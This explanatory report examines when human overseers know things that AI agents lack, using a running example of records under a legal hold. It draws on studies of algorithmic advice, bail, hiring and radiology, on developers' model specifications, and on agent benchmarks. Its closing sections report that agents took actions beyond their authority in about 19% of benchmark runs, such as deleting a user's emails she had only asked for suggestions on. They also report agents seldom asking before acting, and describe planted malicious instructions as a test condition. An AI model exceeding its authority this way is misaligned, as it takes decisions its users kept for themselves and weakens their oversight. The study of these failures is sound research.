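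Noti and Chen went further and trained a system to look at each first estimate and show the algorithm's only when it was likely to help. It did so for 37% of defendants. Their quadratic score gives 1 for a perfect prediction and takes off the square of the error:

| | Score of people's final predictions |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.719 |
| Advice every time | 0.770 |
| Advice when the system expected it to help | 0.781 |
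| Advice whenever it really was better than the first estimate | 0.825 |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. People given selective advice also kept using zeros, in 11.0% of their predictions. When the advice differed from their own estimate, they adopted it exactly in 74% of cases, compared with 31% for people who saw advice every time. Part of that gap may be due to better-chosen advice, but when the researchers chose the defendants at random, people who got advice less often also followed it more.

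Anyone can guess a risk percentage without help, but the owner of the files can't easily answer "Is there anything I should know before I clear the disk?" because nearly everything she knows is irrelevant and she has no cue to what matters. Seeing the plan helps, because she may think of the lawsuit only when she sees a customer's name on the list of files to delete.

The two orders can be combined. The agent could first ask a narrow question that doesn't reveal its recommendation, such as "Who else might need customer records from before 2018, and for what?" Then it could show the list of files, and argue for deletion only if she still wants to know why. This makes sense for permanent deletions, but would be a nuisance for temporary files because it takes more of her time than a single message.

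### Whose picture of the task needs correcting?

Much research on explanation in planning assumes that the human is the one missing something. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) made this assumption explicit in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In one of their examples, a robot has to tuck in its arms and crouch before it drives off, because otherwise it might topple. To someone who doesn't know this, the movements look pointless. The plan is the best one according to the robot's model of the task, M(robot), but not according to the human's, M(human).

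An explanation, in their definition, is a set of changes E that brings the human's model closer to the robot's, so that:

The robot's plan is optimal in M(human) + E

The robot can look for the smallest set of changes that achieves this. Here it only has to tell the person that it must tuck in its arms and crouch before driving. It can leave out the other differences between the two models, because they don't affect whether the plan looks best.

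This is an efficient way to explain a robot's own body, which it presumably knows better than a bystander does. It goes wrong when the human's model is the accurate one. Suppose the owner correctly believes that some records are under a legal hold, but the agent's model contains no hold. The method treats that difference as a mistake in her model. An agent that followed the definition literally could "explain" deleting the records by telling her that there is no hold. The definition also counts an explanation as complete once the plan looks best to her, so a persuasive account of the wrong plan would qualify.

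Sreedharan has since worked on a version that gives the human more authority. *Expectation Alignment* (2024), by Mechergui and Sreedharan, defines a badly specified objective in terms of what the user expected the agent to bring about. The agent uses the objective she wrote to infer what she might have expected, and checks with her. Her expectations set the standard for success, though she may still be wrong about how the world works. This approach handles values better than facts. To learn about the hold, the agent would also have to change its own model when she disagrees, as the barley-farming agent did when its expert told it about pesticide.

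An agent could use the same comparison of models to decide what to ask. If it predicts that the owner would keep a folder it plans to delete, it can ask what she knows about the folder instead of preparing an argument. This requires a fairly good picture of her beliefs. If legal holds appear in neither its model of the company nor its model of her, the two models match and it finds nothing to ask about. Only something she does, such as hesitating over a name, would show that her beliefs differ from the agent's.

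### A request that tells the overseer nothing

An agent that has found a real danger may still fail to get help if the overseer can't tell why it is asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. But the robot doesn't know how much she values speed or how much she minds an accident.

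| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the bracket is damaged | Chance if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| The item drops | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 30% faster | +500 | 0% | 80% |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |
| **Average value** | | **−840** | **+430** |

Before the robot says anything, the operator thinks there is a 30% chance of damage. Letting the robot proceed is then worth:

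0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

Stopping it is worth 0, so she lets it go ahead. She would stop it only if she thought the chance of damage was above 430 ÷ 1,270, or about 34%.

Now suppose the robot can only ask "Shall I proceed?", and she treats the question as routine. Her estimate stays at 30%, so she says yes. The robot can foresee that asking would lower the value by 100 and achieve nothing, so it doesn't ask and carries out a grasp with an average value of −840. They have the same goal, and together they had enough information to avoid this grasp.

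The problem disappears if they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage. A request then raises her estimate of the chance of damage from 30% to 100%, and she stops the grasp. The robot is still unsure what she cares about and thinks there is a 50% chance that she is an operator who would want to stop. Asking is worthwhile as long as that chance is above 100 ÷ 840, or about 12%. With this shared understanding, they score an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100), or 96, points more than if the robot never asked.

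Needless requests wear this understanding away. If the robot always asks about damaged brackets and also asks about a share f of the sound ones, a request persuades the operator to stop only if:

0.3 × 840 > 0.7 × f × 430

That holds for any f below 84%, so the robot in this warehouse can raise many false alarms. But if only 1% of brackets were damaged, the limit would be about 2%. The rarer the danger, the more selective the agent has to be for a request without an explanation to be informative. This applies to legal holds, which are rare.

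Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn what she was missing. Stacks never topple from a sound bracket, so after one accident she can infer that the bracket is damaged. She can also learn from the robot's requests if it keeps asking even when she lets it proceed, and she remembers afterwards that it asks only about damage. In the paper's version, she takes the request into account one round late. Either way, the robot makes a dangerous grasp before she learns. In the mail-order company's case, the equivalent would be destroying evidence.

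Guo and Spiess (2026) describe a related misreading in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, which studies algorithms that show a person a few important facts about a case instead of recommending an answer. A sophisticated reader considers why the algorithm picked those facts, while a naive one considers only the facts themselves. The operator in the warehouse is naive in the same way, because they take in the agent's question without considering why the agent asked it.

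The robot could most simply solve its problem by saying "The shelf bracket has partly collapsed", but the model doesn't allow this. A stated reason works however often the agent asks, provided that the overseer understands and believes it. The agent at the mail-order company is worse off than the robot because it hasn't found the danger and so can't report it. It can still report what it looked at, what it couldn't interpret, and what kind of fact would change its mind.

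### What a good request contains

Here is a request that the owner would probably approve without thinking of the lawsuit:

> May I delete 412 old customer records? They are past the seven-year tax limit, nobody has opened them since 2019, and deleting them will save $40 a month.

The following one gives her a better chance:

> Does anyone still need these 412 customer records, for example for a lawsuit, an audit or another project? I plan to delete them permanently. I chose them by age, size and date last opened, and I have not seen any legal files or project plans. Eleven of the records are tagged "LH-3", which I don't understand. The names are attached, with those eleven first. If you aren't sure, who would know? I will leave everything where it is until I hear from you.

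The agent puts the question first because the overseer may not read to the end. The question names kinds of facts to help her remember relevant ones. It mentions a lawsuit because a language model can list lawsuits as a general possibility without any information about this one. The agent also lists its inputs in case its examples miss the real problem. Balakrishnan and colleagues' results suggest that such a list is useful even without the reasoning behind it.

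Most explanations would leave out the tag, because an agent explains a decision by giving the facts that led to it, and "LH-3" played no part. But the owner's knowledge is most likely to help with observations the agent can't interpret. She may not have been thinking about the lawsuit, but she or the lawyer could recognise the code immediately. The agent should choose such details carefully, since a list of all forty columns would make the one that matters hard to find.

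The agent includes the names to cover preferences that she can't put into a rule. It asks who would know because of the migration, so that she can easily send it to her colleague. The migration is also why the agent promises to leave the files where they are while it waits, instead of moving them to cheaper storage.

The request deliberately leaves out the savings and the tax limit because they are reasons to agree, and the owner can have them once she has answered. As a result, she may refuse a deletion that she would have approved if she had known what it saved. The shorter request would be good enough for a batch that the agent could restore.

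This wording hasn't been proven to work. The experiments behind it asked people about house prices, product demand and defendants, and mostly showed them the missing fact. If the agent sent the same message for every batch, the owner would start skipping the line about legal files too. The agent should keep the long form for permanent deletions and change the details to fit each batch.

The agent should read her reply as carefully as it wrote the request. If she writes only "Yes, go ahead", she has approved the deletion without saying what "LH-3" means or whether anyone has checked with the lawyer. The agent should ask about those eleven records again before it deletes them.

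## How much is the overseer's extra knowledge worth?

Every question an agent sends takes up the owner's time, so it matters how often she knows something that improves the decision. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1950s. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgments with predictions from simple formulas, and gave an example that favours people. A formula predicts a man will go to the cinema this week, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because it has no input for broken legs and nobody could list every such event in advance.

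Even so, Meehl found that formulas usually did at least as well as clinicians. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl replied to the broken-leg example by arguing that people who are free to override a formula too often treat ordinary facts as exceptional and overrule predictions that were right.

Suppose the formula is right about 80 people in 100, and the observer reverses ten of its predictions. Each reversal either corrects an error or creates one, so more than half of her reversals must be right for her to improve on the formula. If she picked the ten at random, she would correct two errors on average and create eight. The threshold is much lower when the errors she corrects do far more harm than the ones she creates, as with the owner's mostly mistaken stops at the mail-order company.

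### Overrides in hiring and bail

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and the 445 hiring managers could follow the rating or ignore it. The firms constantly struggled to keep workers, and the median worker left after 99 days. Once a firm introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

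The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. If managers made exceptions only when they had learned something good about an applicant, for example in an interview, those who made the most exceptions should have made the best hires. Instead, the workers they hired left sooner. At the firms that also recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

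This doesn't show that every exception was a mistake, since a manager may have both real inside knowledge and a strong bias. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so if every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire looked like an exception.

Bail decisions are easier to evaluate because the law gives judges a single aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. The judges had to release most defendants while keeping down misconduct before trial (missed court dates and new arrests). An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

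A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees about who is risky, or because she wants to release more people. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers projected their misconduct from the records of more lenient judges. This works because the court assigns judges to cases almost at random.

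On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably, so a court couldn't simply give those judges more freedom.

The better judges apparently made better use of private information. Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, so the researchers built a model that predicted judges' decisions from those inputs alone. The better judges outperformed this model of their own behaviour, which suggests they knew something useful that wasn't in the inputs. The other judges did worse than the model, so whatever they added was mostly noise. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health,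 drug problems and money, and the others on demographic factors such as race.

These judges had little chance to learn about anything like a broken leg. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked no questions during it. The results are good evidence that people misuse weak extra information, but we can infer less from them about an owner who has just spoken to her lawyer.

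### Radiologists who know the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, or the X-ray with an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes on why the patient needed the scan, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI system had.

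The history improved the radiologists' assessments, so they had valuable knowledge that the system lacked. The AI predictions did not help on average, although the system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions improved the assessments when it was very confident and made them worse when it was unsure. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

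The radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both were based partly on the same X-ray. If the radiologist and the AI system both respond to the same faint shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judgments. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI system alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes.

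If an overseer combines her knowledge with an agent's advice this badly, it may be better to give her knowledge to the agent, or to let her decide without the agent's recommendation. Hospitals can't always give an agent that knowledge, because privacy law and practical obstacles make clinical histories hard to collect for training.

### A test for extra knowledge

A person who is less accurate than an algorithm may still know something that it doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed a test for this. Let X be everything the algorithm sees, Y the outcome and Ŷ the person's judgment. If the person adds nothing, then:

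Y ⟂ Ŷ | X

This means that among cases with the same X, the person's judgment is unrelated to the outcome. To check, the researchers find pairs of cases with identical inputs, randomly swap the person's two judgments within each pair, and count the errors. They repeat this many times. Swapping should not change the number of errors on average if the person knows nothing extra. If the real judgments nearly always have fewer errors than the swapped ones, the person can tell apart cases that the algorithm cannot, and an agent's blind spots are cases of this kind.

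Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit to hospital. A standard risk score uses nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure, to help with this decision.

| Who decides | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients needing hospital who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
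| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been more accurate than the doctors' decisions, and would have missed hardly any more patients who needed hospital care. But the doctors still knew something extra. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, there were 44 in which the doctors admitted only one patient and only one needed hospital care. In 42 of those pairs, the doctors admitted the patient who needed it. One possible reason is that a doctor can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score doesn't include.

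The outcome partly depends on the doctors' decisions. It included urgent treatment in hospital, which patients at home couldn't get, so admission itself may have made some patients appear to have needed hospital. This problem is smaller because other specialists usually decided on the treatment, and because patients who died or came back within 30 days also counted as needing hospital.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use the same idea in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* to decide when to include human judgment. They prove that adding it selectively, where it can distinguish cases that an algorithm cannot, improves predictions.

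The test is harder to interpret when people's actions are meant to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to college advisers at Georgia State University, who used an early-warning system but also talked to their students. In an example based on a real case, a student can't walk far because of a medical condition, so the adviser plans a timetable with classrooms close together. The advisers recorded 20 kinds of intervention. After the researchers matched similar students, five of these were significantly related to students' grades or to whether they stayed enrolled.

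Those five kinds made up 67% of all interventions, a share the researchers call "potentially" expert. The true share could be much lower, because a kind of intervention can pass the test even if many instances of it were poor choices. The researchers also matched students mainly on what the university knew about them at enrollment, so if an adviser reacted to last term's grades, the test could count that as extra knowledge, even though a warning system could use those grades too.

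Schechtman and colleagues also proved that records of inputs, actions and outcomes alone can't establish that an action was expert. For example, three of the five kinds of intervention were associated with lower grades. The advisers may have harmed those students, or they may have spotted struggling students the system had missed. The researchers therefore read the advisers' notes, which mentioned money problems, career goals and personal circumstances.

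### When should extra context matter?

In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) ask how much a person should expect to gain by explaining unusual circumstances. In their model, a black-box algorithm uses the same large set of facts about everyone. A human evaluator can take in fewer facts, but can learn different ones about each person through conversation. The value of context is the most a person could gain if the human learned a limited number of these extra facts rather than none.

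The expected value of context provably falls to zero as the number of possible facts grows, assuming the person doesn't know in advance how the extra facts affect the outcome. The proof also assumes that having more possible facts doesn't make the outcome more predictable overall, but the result still holds if this assumption is relaxed.

Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts might matter to a diagnosis, and a doctor can learn two of them. Even the best of the 190 possible pairs barely changes her prediction. Whichever pair she learns, 2^18, or 262,144, combinations of the other facts remain possible, and her best prediction is an average over all of them. Averages over so many combinations hardly differ. Adding more possible facts gives her more pairs to choose from, but it makes the averages more alike even faster.

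A patient who wants an accurate diagnosis should therefore prefer the black box once there are enough facts. If the black box has 90% of the facts and the human has 10%, 14 facts are enough under mild conditions. But someone who dislikes risk, such as a worker whose wage depends directly on the evaluation, should prefer the human evaluator, who learns less and so gives evaluations closer to the average.

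The theorem doesn't apply to the broken leg, because everyone knows in advance how a broken leg affects the chance of going to the cinema. Iakovlev and Liang give a similar example of a patient with a possible thyroid condition who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster. The patient knows that having lived there raises the risk of thyroid disease, so mentioning it can be very valuable. Context can also remain valuable if only a few facts matter and the person can disclose all of them.

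A legal hold has a known effect, so asking about one is worthwhile even if a long, open-ended conversation about the company would not be. The model also leaves out information that only the human can access, which is often the reason for consulting an overseer.

### What an override can mean

Suppose the agent at the mail-order company proposes to delete 70 of 100 old folders, and the owner tells it to delete only 60. She may know something the agent doesn't, want something different, or have made a mistake. The agent should follow her instruction in each case, but what it does with the next hundred folders depends on the reason.

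If the reason is a fact, she can usually name it and somebody else can often confirm it. The lawyer can check the register of holds, and the colleague can say when the migration will finish. A fact may also explain why she kept those folders and not others. They may all belong to one customer, for example. The agent should stop relying on the fact once it is no longer true.

If the overseer's reason is a value, she will make the same choice even when she and the agent agree on all the facts and likely consequences. She kept 40 folders and the agent would have kept 30, so it can use the bail study's method to work out which 40 it would have kept at her rate. If the lists match, she probably ranks the folders the same way and is just more cautious. If they differ, she may be using a fact or preference that the agent lacks, or she may have made mistakes.

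The overseer will probably reverse a mistaken decision once the agent shows her the relevant file. She may also make mistakes after events unrelated to the case. The less skilled bail judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Similarly, an owner who has just read about another company's data disaster may refuse every deletion for a week.

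The risk of blame can also affect what overseers do. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the election, with little change in misconduct. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judge. An owner who has doubts about a deletion may therefore approve it anyway, because she expects less blame if the agent recommended it.

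A small company can't rely on statistics to find out whether the overseer knows something extra. Even with 1,000 matched pairs of patients, only 44 pairs helped to show whether the doctors did. The agent will usually learn more by asking "Is there something special about these ten folders, or should I keep more old folders in general?" It can then record her answer and when to check it again.

### When accuracy is the wrong measure

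All these tests need an outcome that everyone agrees to aim for. The bail judges had one because the law required them to consider only misconduct. Angelova and colleagues point out that the same comparison would be difficult for criminal sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may pursue several aims. An algorithm that predicts the outcome for one aim can't show that a person was wrong to give weight to another.

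The owner's attachment to her customer history is a value of this kind, and no later outcome can prove her wrong about what she wants. But if she keeps old orders because she thinks they help win customers back, she is making a prediction the company can test. The agent should ask which reason she has before it treats that reason as beyond dispute or tries to correct it.

An accuracy test can also give the wrong result for a constraint. Suppose the lawyer stops a deletion because of a legal hold, and the lawsuit then settles without anyone asking for the records. A test that checked only whether a court needed the records would count the lawyer's decision as a false alarm. But the company had to keep them while the hold was in force, whatever happened later. The agent should instead check whether the lawyer had the authority to impose the hold, which records it covers and whether it still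 applies.

### From prediction tools to agents

The tools in these studies used limited information. The hospital score used nine characteristics, and the hiring test used answers to a questionnaire. A language-model agent can read doctors' notes, emails and contracts, and can ask questions, so it may already have much of the information that gave people an advantage over older tools.

Agents' mistakes are also harder to count. When the owner stops a deletion, nobody learns whether it would have done harm, just as nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. The bail researchers could estimate what defendants would have done because many judges handled similar cases, but the mail-order company has one owner and few lawsuits.

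The argument about too many broken legs depends on the formula being good. The hiring test and the bail algorithm were built from data on how earlier workers and defendants turned out, and researchers could check them against thousands of later cases. An agent's plan to delete one company's records usually has no such track record, and in the tests described earlier, agents rarely asked about missing constraints. Until an agent has shown that it makes good decisions on similar tasks, the finding that people override good formulas too often gives it little reason to discount what its overseer says.

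## What do developers tell their models to do about missing context, and do the models do it?

Agents have no track record on most tasks, so how they handle missing context depends heavily on how developers train them. Two leading developers have published how they want their models to behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published a Model Spec.

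### What Anthropic tells Claude

In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it expects most model failures to come from harmful values, limited knowledge (of the model itself, the world or the setting it is working in), or too little wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. Missing context falls under limited knowledge. For example, an agent might delete records because it doesn't know about the legal hold on them.

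Claude often can't check who it is talking to or remember earlier conversations. If it finds something suspicious in a company's files, it may not know whether there is a legitimate business reason for it, whether other people already know, or whether somebody is investigating. Somebody may also have planted the evidence to deceive Claude. A human employee could talk to a colleague or take time to think, but Claude usually can't.

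Anthropic therefore wants Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue when it has doubts, rather than take drastic action on its own, because these responses do less harm if Claude has misread the situation. Suppose it finds payments in the mail-order company's books that look like fraud but are legitimate. If it asks the owner about them, she loses a minute. If it refuses to process them, she has to do it herself. If it freezes the account or writes to the police, it may do lasting damage before anyone can explain the payments. Every copy of a Claude model is also likely to make the same mistake, so a bad policy does harm in many places at once.

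Anthropic says Claude should ideally raise concerns before it starts a task, because half-finished work can do more harm than finishing or never starting. It compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation she has doubts about instead of stopping halfway through. This advice covers only doubts Claude has at the start, but in the HiL-Bench experiments most gaps became visible only after the work had begun. For long tasks, Anthropic also says Claude should look for ways to ask a question while it keeps working, and should take special care just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile.

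Anthropic also tries to supply some of the missing context itself, through more specific guidelines that "often reflect detailed knowledge or context that Claude doesn’t have by default". It wants Claude to put these guidelines ahead of ordinary helpfulness. But Anthropic can't write a guideline about one customer's lawsuit against one mail-order company, so the company has to tell Claude about it.

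### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI (2025) gave more detailed instructions for agents in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that fits several readings, or make a safe guess, "stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate". It should avoid trivial questions by assuming the user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. When it can take actions, it should lean towards caution and limit the irreversible damage a misunderstanding could do.

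OpenAI's main safeguard is an agreed scope of autonomy. The user and the model settle which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model lists what it plans to do, including its assumptions that the user prefers non-stop flights and will spend up to $4,000. The user can then correct assumptions about details they hadn't thought to mention. The model must stay within the agreed scope, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also warns against a scope so narrow that the user gets used to approving everything, as happened to the owner with 25 requests a day.

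The instructions on side effects apply even when the request is clear. The model should prefer actions that it can easily reverse, and before an irreversible step it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run. In OpenAI's example, which resembles the mail-order company's problem, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The model offers to show a list before it unsubscribes from anything, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

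OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. The update also revised the guidance on side effects. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions line by line and judged them similar in both philosophy and practice.

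The two companies agree on a good deal, but they divide the work differently. Anthropic asks Claude to assume that its picture is incomplete and to limit what it does based on its own conclusions. OpenAI relies more on agreeing the scope in advance, so the user has to read the proposed scope and notice what is wrong with it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI still expects the model to fill in missing details on its own within that scope, while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

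Neither approach helps much when the agent has no doubts. The order to delete old customer records is clear, so an instruction to ask about unclear requests doesn't apply. A proposed scope that included "permanently delete 412 customer records" might or might not remind the owner of the lawsuit. The preference for reversible actions is more reliable, because it protects the records even if neither the owner nor the agent thinks of a legal hold.

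### When "you may lack context" becomes an excuse

A model always lacks some context, so it could use this as an excuse never to object. A dishonest overseer could also exploit the missing context. Suppose the owner wants to destroy the evidence and falsely tells the agent that the lawyer has lifted the hold. A model that has learned to expect legitimate reasons it can't see may be easier to fool.

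Anthropic replies in part that limited context counts against drastic action much more than against refusal. It writes that accepting oversight does not mean "blind obedience", even towards Anthropic. Claude may decline to take part in something that looks wrong and say so. It should also be suspicious of appeals to urgency or special authority, and check important approvals against other information it has. For example, the agent at the mail-order company could look for the lawyer's release in the register, or ask the lawyer. On passivity, Anthropic rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and treats unhelpfulness as a real loss.

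Anthropic accepts that its instructions will sometimes lead to worse outcomes. It wants Claude not to undermine human oversight even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, so the request applies whether or not the overseer knows more. For now, it has also largely ruled out Claude reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, though it grants that this could sometimes be right.

OpenAI took a similar position in the 2025 edition. Its models may push back politely, as a conscientious employee would, but must not enforce law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. OpenAI runs automated monitoring instead, and after human review it may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. An owner quietly destroying evidence in a commercial lawsuit would probably not meet those criteria.

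These replies are reasonable when a model detects possible wrongdoing, but they don't protect one that has accepted a false story, because it finds no reason to refuse. The mail-order company needs a second source for facts of this kind, such as a register that only the lawyer can edit.

### Writing the context down

An overseer can also write down context the agent would otherwise lack before it starts. Programmers often do this with a context file, commonly called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of each task. The file may explain how to test the software, which tools to use and which parts of the code not to change.

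A trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is a well-known reason to think this could help. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each one. The programmers expected the tools to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with them. METR thought one likely reason was that the programmers had unwritten knowledge of their projects that the tools lacked. It listed several other likely reasons, and the trial couldn't separate them.

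The slowdown is out of date. In a follow-up that METR began later in 2025, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new participants 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant. METR considered both unreliable because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. Neither trial tested whether writing down the unwritten knowledge would have helped.

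Gloaguen and colleagues tested that more directly in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) by running coding agents on the same tasks with and without a context file. Files written by the projects' own developers raised the success rate by only about 4% on average, while files written by a language model lowered it by about 3%. The files also made the agents' work more expensive, typically by over 20%.

When a file named a particular tool, the agents used it far more often, so they were not ignoring the files. Many files were unhelpful because they repeated what an agent could find for itself or added requirements that made the task harder. When the researchers removed the project's other documentation, the model-written files did help. This fits the criticality and guessability score from *LHAW*, under which an overview of the folders is worth very little to an agent that can list them. Gloaguen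 and colleagues recommend that people who write these files include only minimal requirements in them.

Their test measured whether the finished code worked, so it is a poor measure of the value of a line such as "Never delete anything tagged LH-3". AM-Bench found that agents without a constraint finished about as many tasks as before but broke the constraint. A context file could therefore prevent a disaster without improving the success rate.

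### Judging an action and taking one

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how models decide between acting and asking. Each of its 156 scenarios contains an instruction, some background and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, is reasonable. Permanently deleting it is harder to justify, even though the instruction is the same.

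Ten models judged every scenario five times. Forty-eight matched pairs of scenarios, built to differ in one feature, showed what influenced them:

| Change to the scenario | Fall in how often models chose to act |
|---|---|
| The user no longer asked for the action | 78 to 100 percentage points |
| The action became irreversible | 17 to 63 points |
| A mistake became more serious | 0 to 65 points |

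Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. So when shown a proposed action, these models react strongly if nobody requested it, and less consistently if it is irreversible. The owner did request the deletion of old customer records, so the main warning sign is that the deletion is permanent. The figures for stakes and irreversibility are rough, because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else.

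Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks. The models had simulated tools and up to three turns, and could ask the user a question at any point. All ten models asked less often than they had when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the share fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

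The two tests differed in several ways, so the results don't show that the models recognized they should ask and chose not to. In the tasks, the model had to come up with an action itself, and nobody mentioned permission. It may never have considered the question it was given in the first test. Whatever explains the different results, a company can't use a model's answers about hypothetical deletions to predict how often it will ask before a real one.

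The same scores can also make a model look better than it is. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that asks for permission whenever certain risky words appear outside the instruction. The rule agreed with the human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. The annotators' majority view is also a limited standard, because they were three computer-science students who often disagreed with one another.

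Written rules worked much better. Pochampally gave three of the models cases in which a written policy settled whether to act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the cases where they should act and the cases where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were needless questions, prompted by a mention of a legal hold or a review that the policy didn't require the model to consider. A model that sees the words "legal hold" may stop even when no rule tells it to. The cases were short, with the policy and all the relevant facts in view, so they don't show how well an agent remembers a rule after hours of work.

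When a model ended a task by asking a question, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." This was enough for 117 of 120 simple requests for permission. Another 107 questions offered an alternative, asked about timing or mixed a request for permission with a request for information, and the model often couldn't proceed with only a yes. A bare "Yes, go ahead" from the mail-order company's owner would not be enough either.

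### How often agents exceed their authority

An agent may also do more than its overseer meant to allow. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes some promotional emails. She loses nothing important, but she had kept those decisions for herself.

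The researchers collected 44 real cases of this kind and developed them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified the instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. They left those actions technically possible and made sure the agent could finish without them. A simulated user answered questions truthfully and refused any proposal that exceeded the agent's authority, but spoke only when the agent asked.

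Four models were run at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. Across combinations of model, effort level and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3. Agents that completed the task exceeded their authority about as often, in 19.1% of runs.

| Condition | Exceeded authority | Compared with | Exceeded authority |
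|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Overstepping would do direct harm | 17.9% | Overstepping would do no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task | 17.6% | Ordinary pressures | 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | 14.0% | Agent did not ask | 21.6% |

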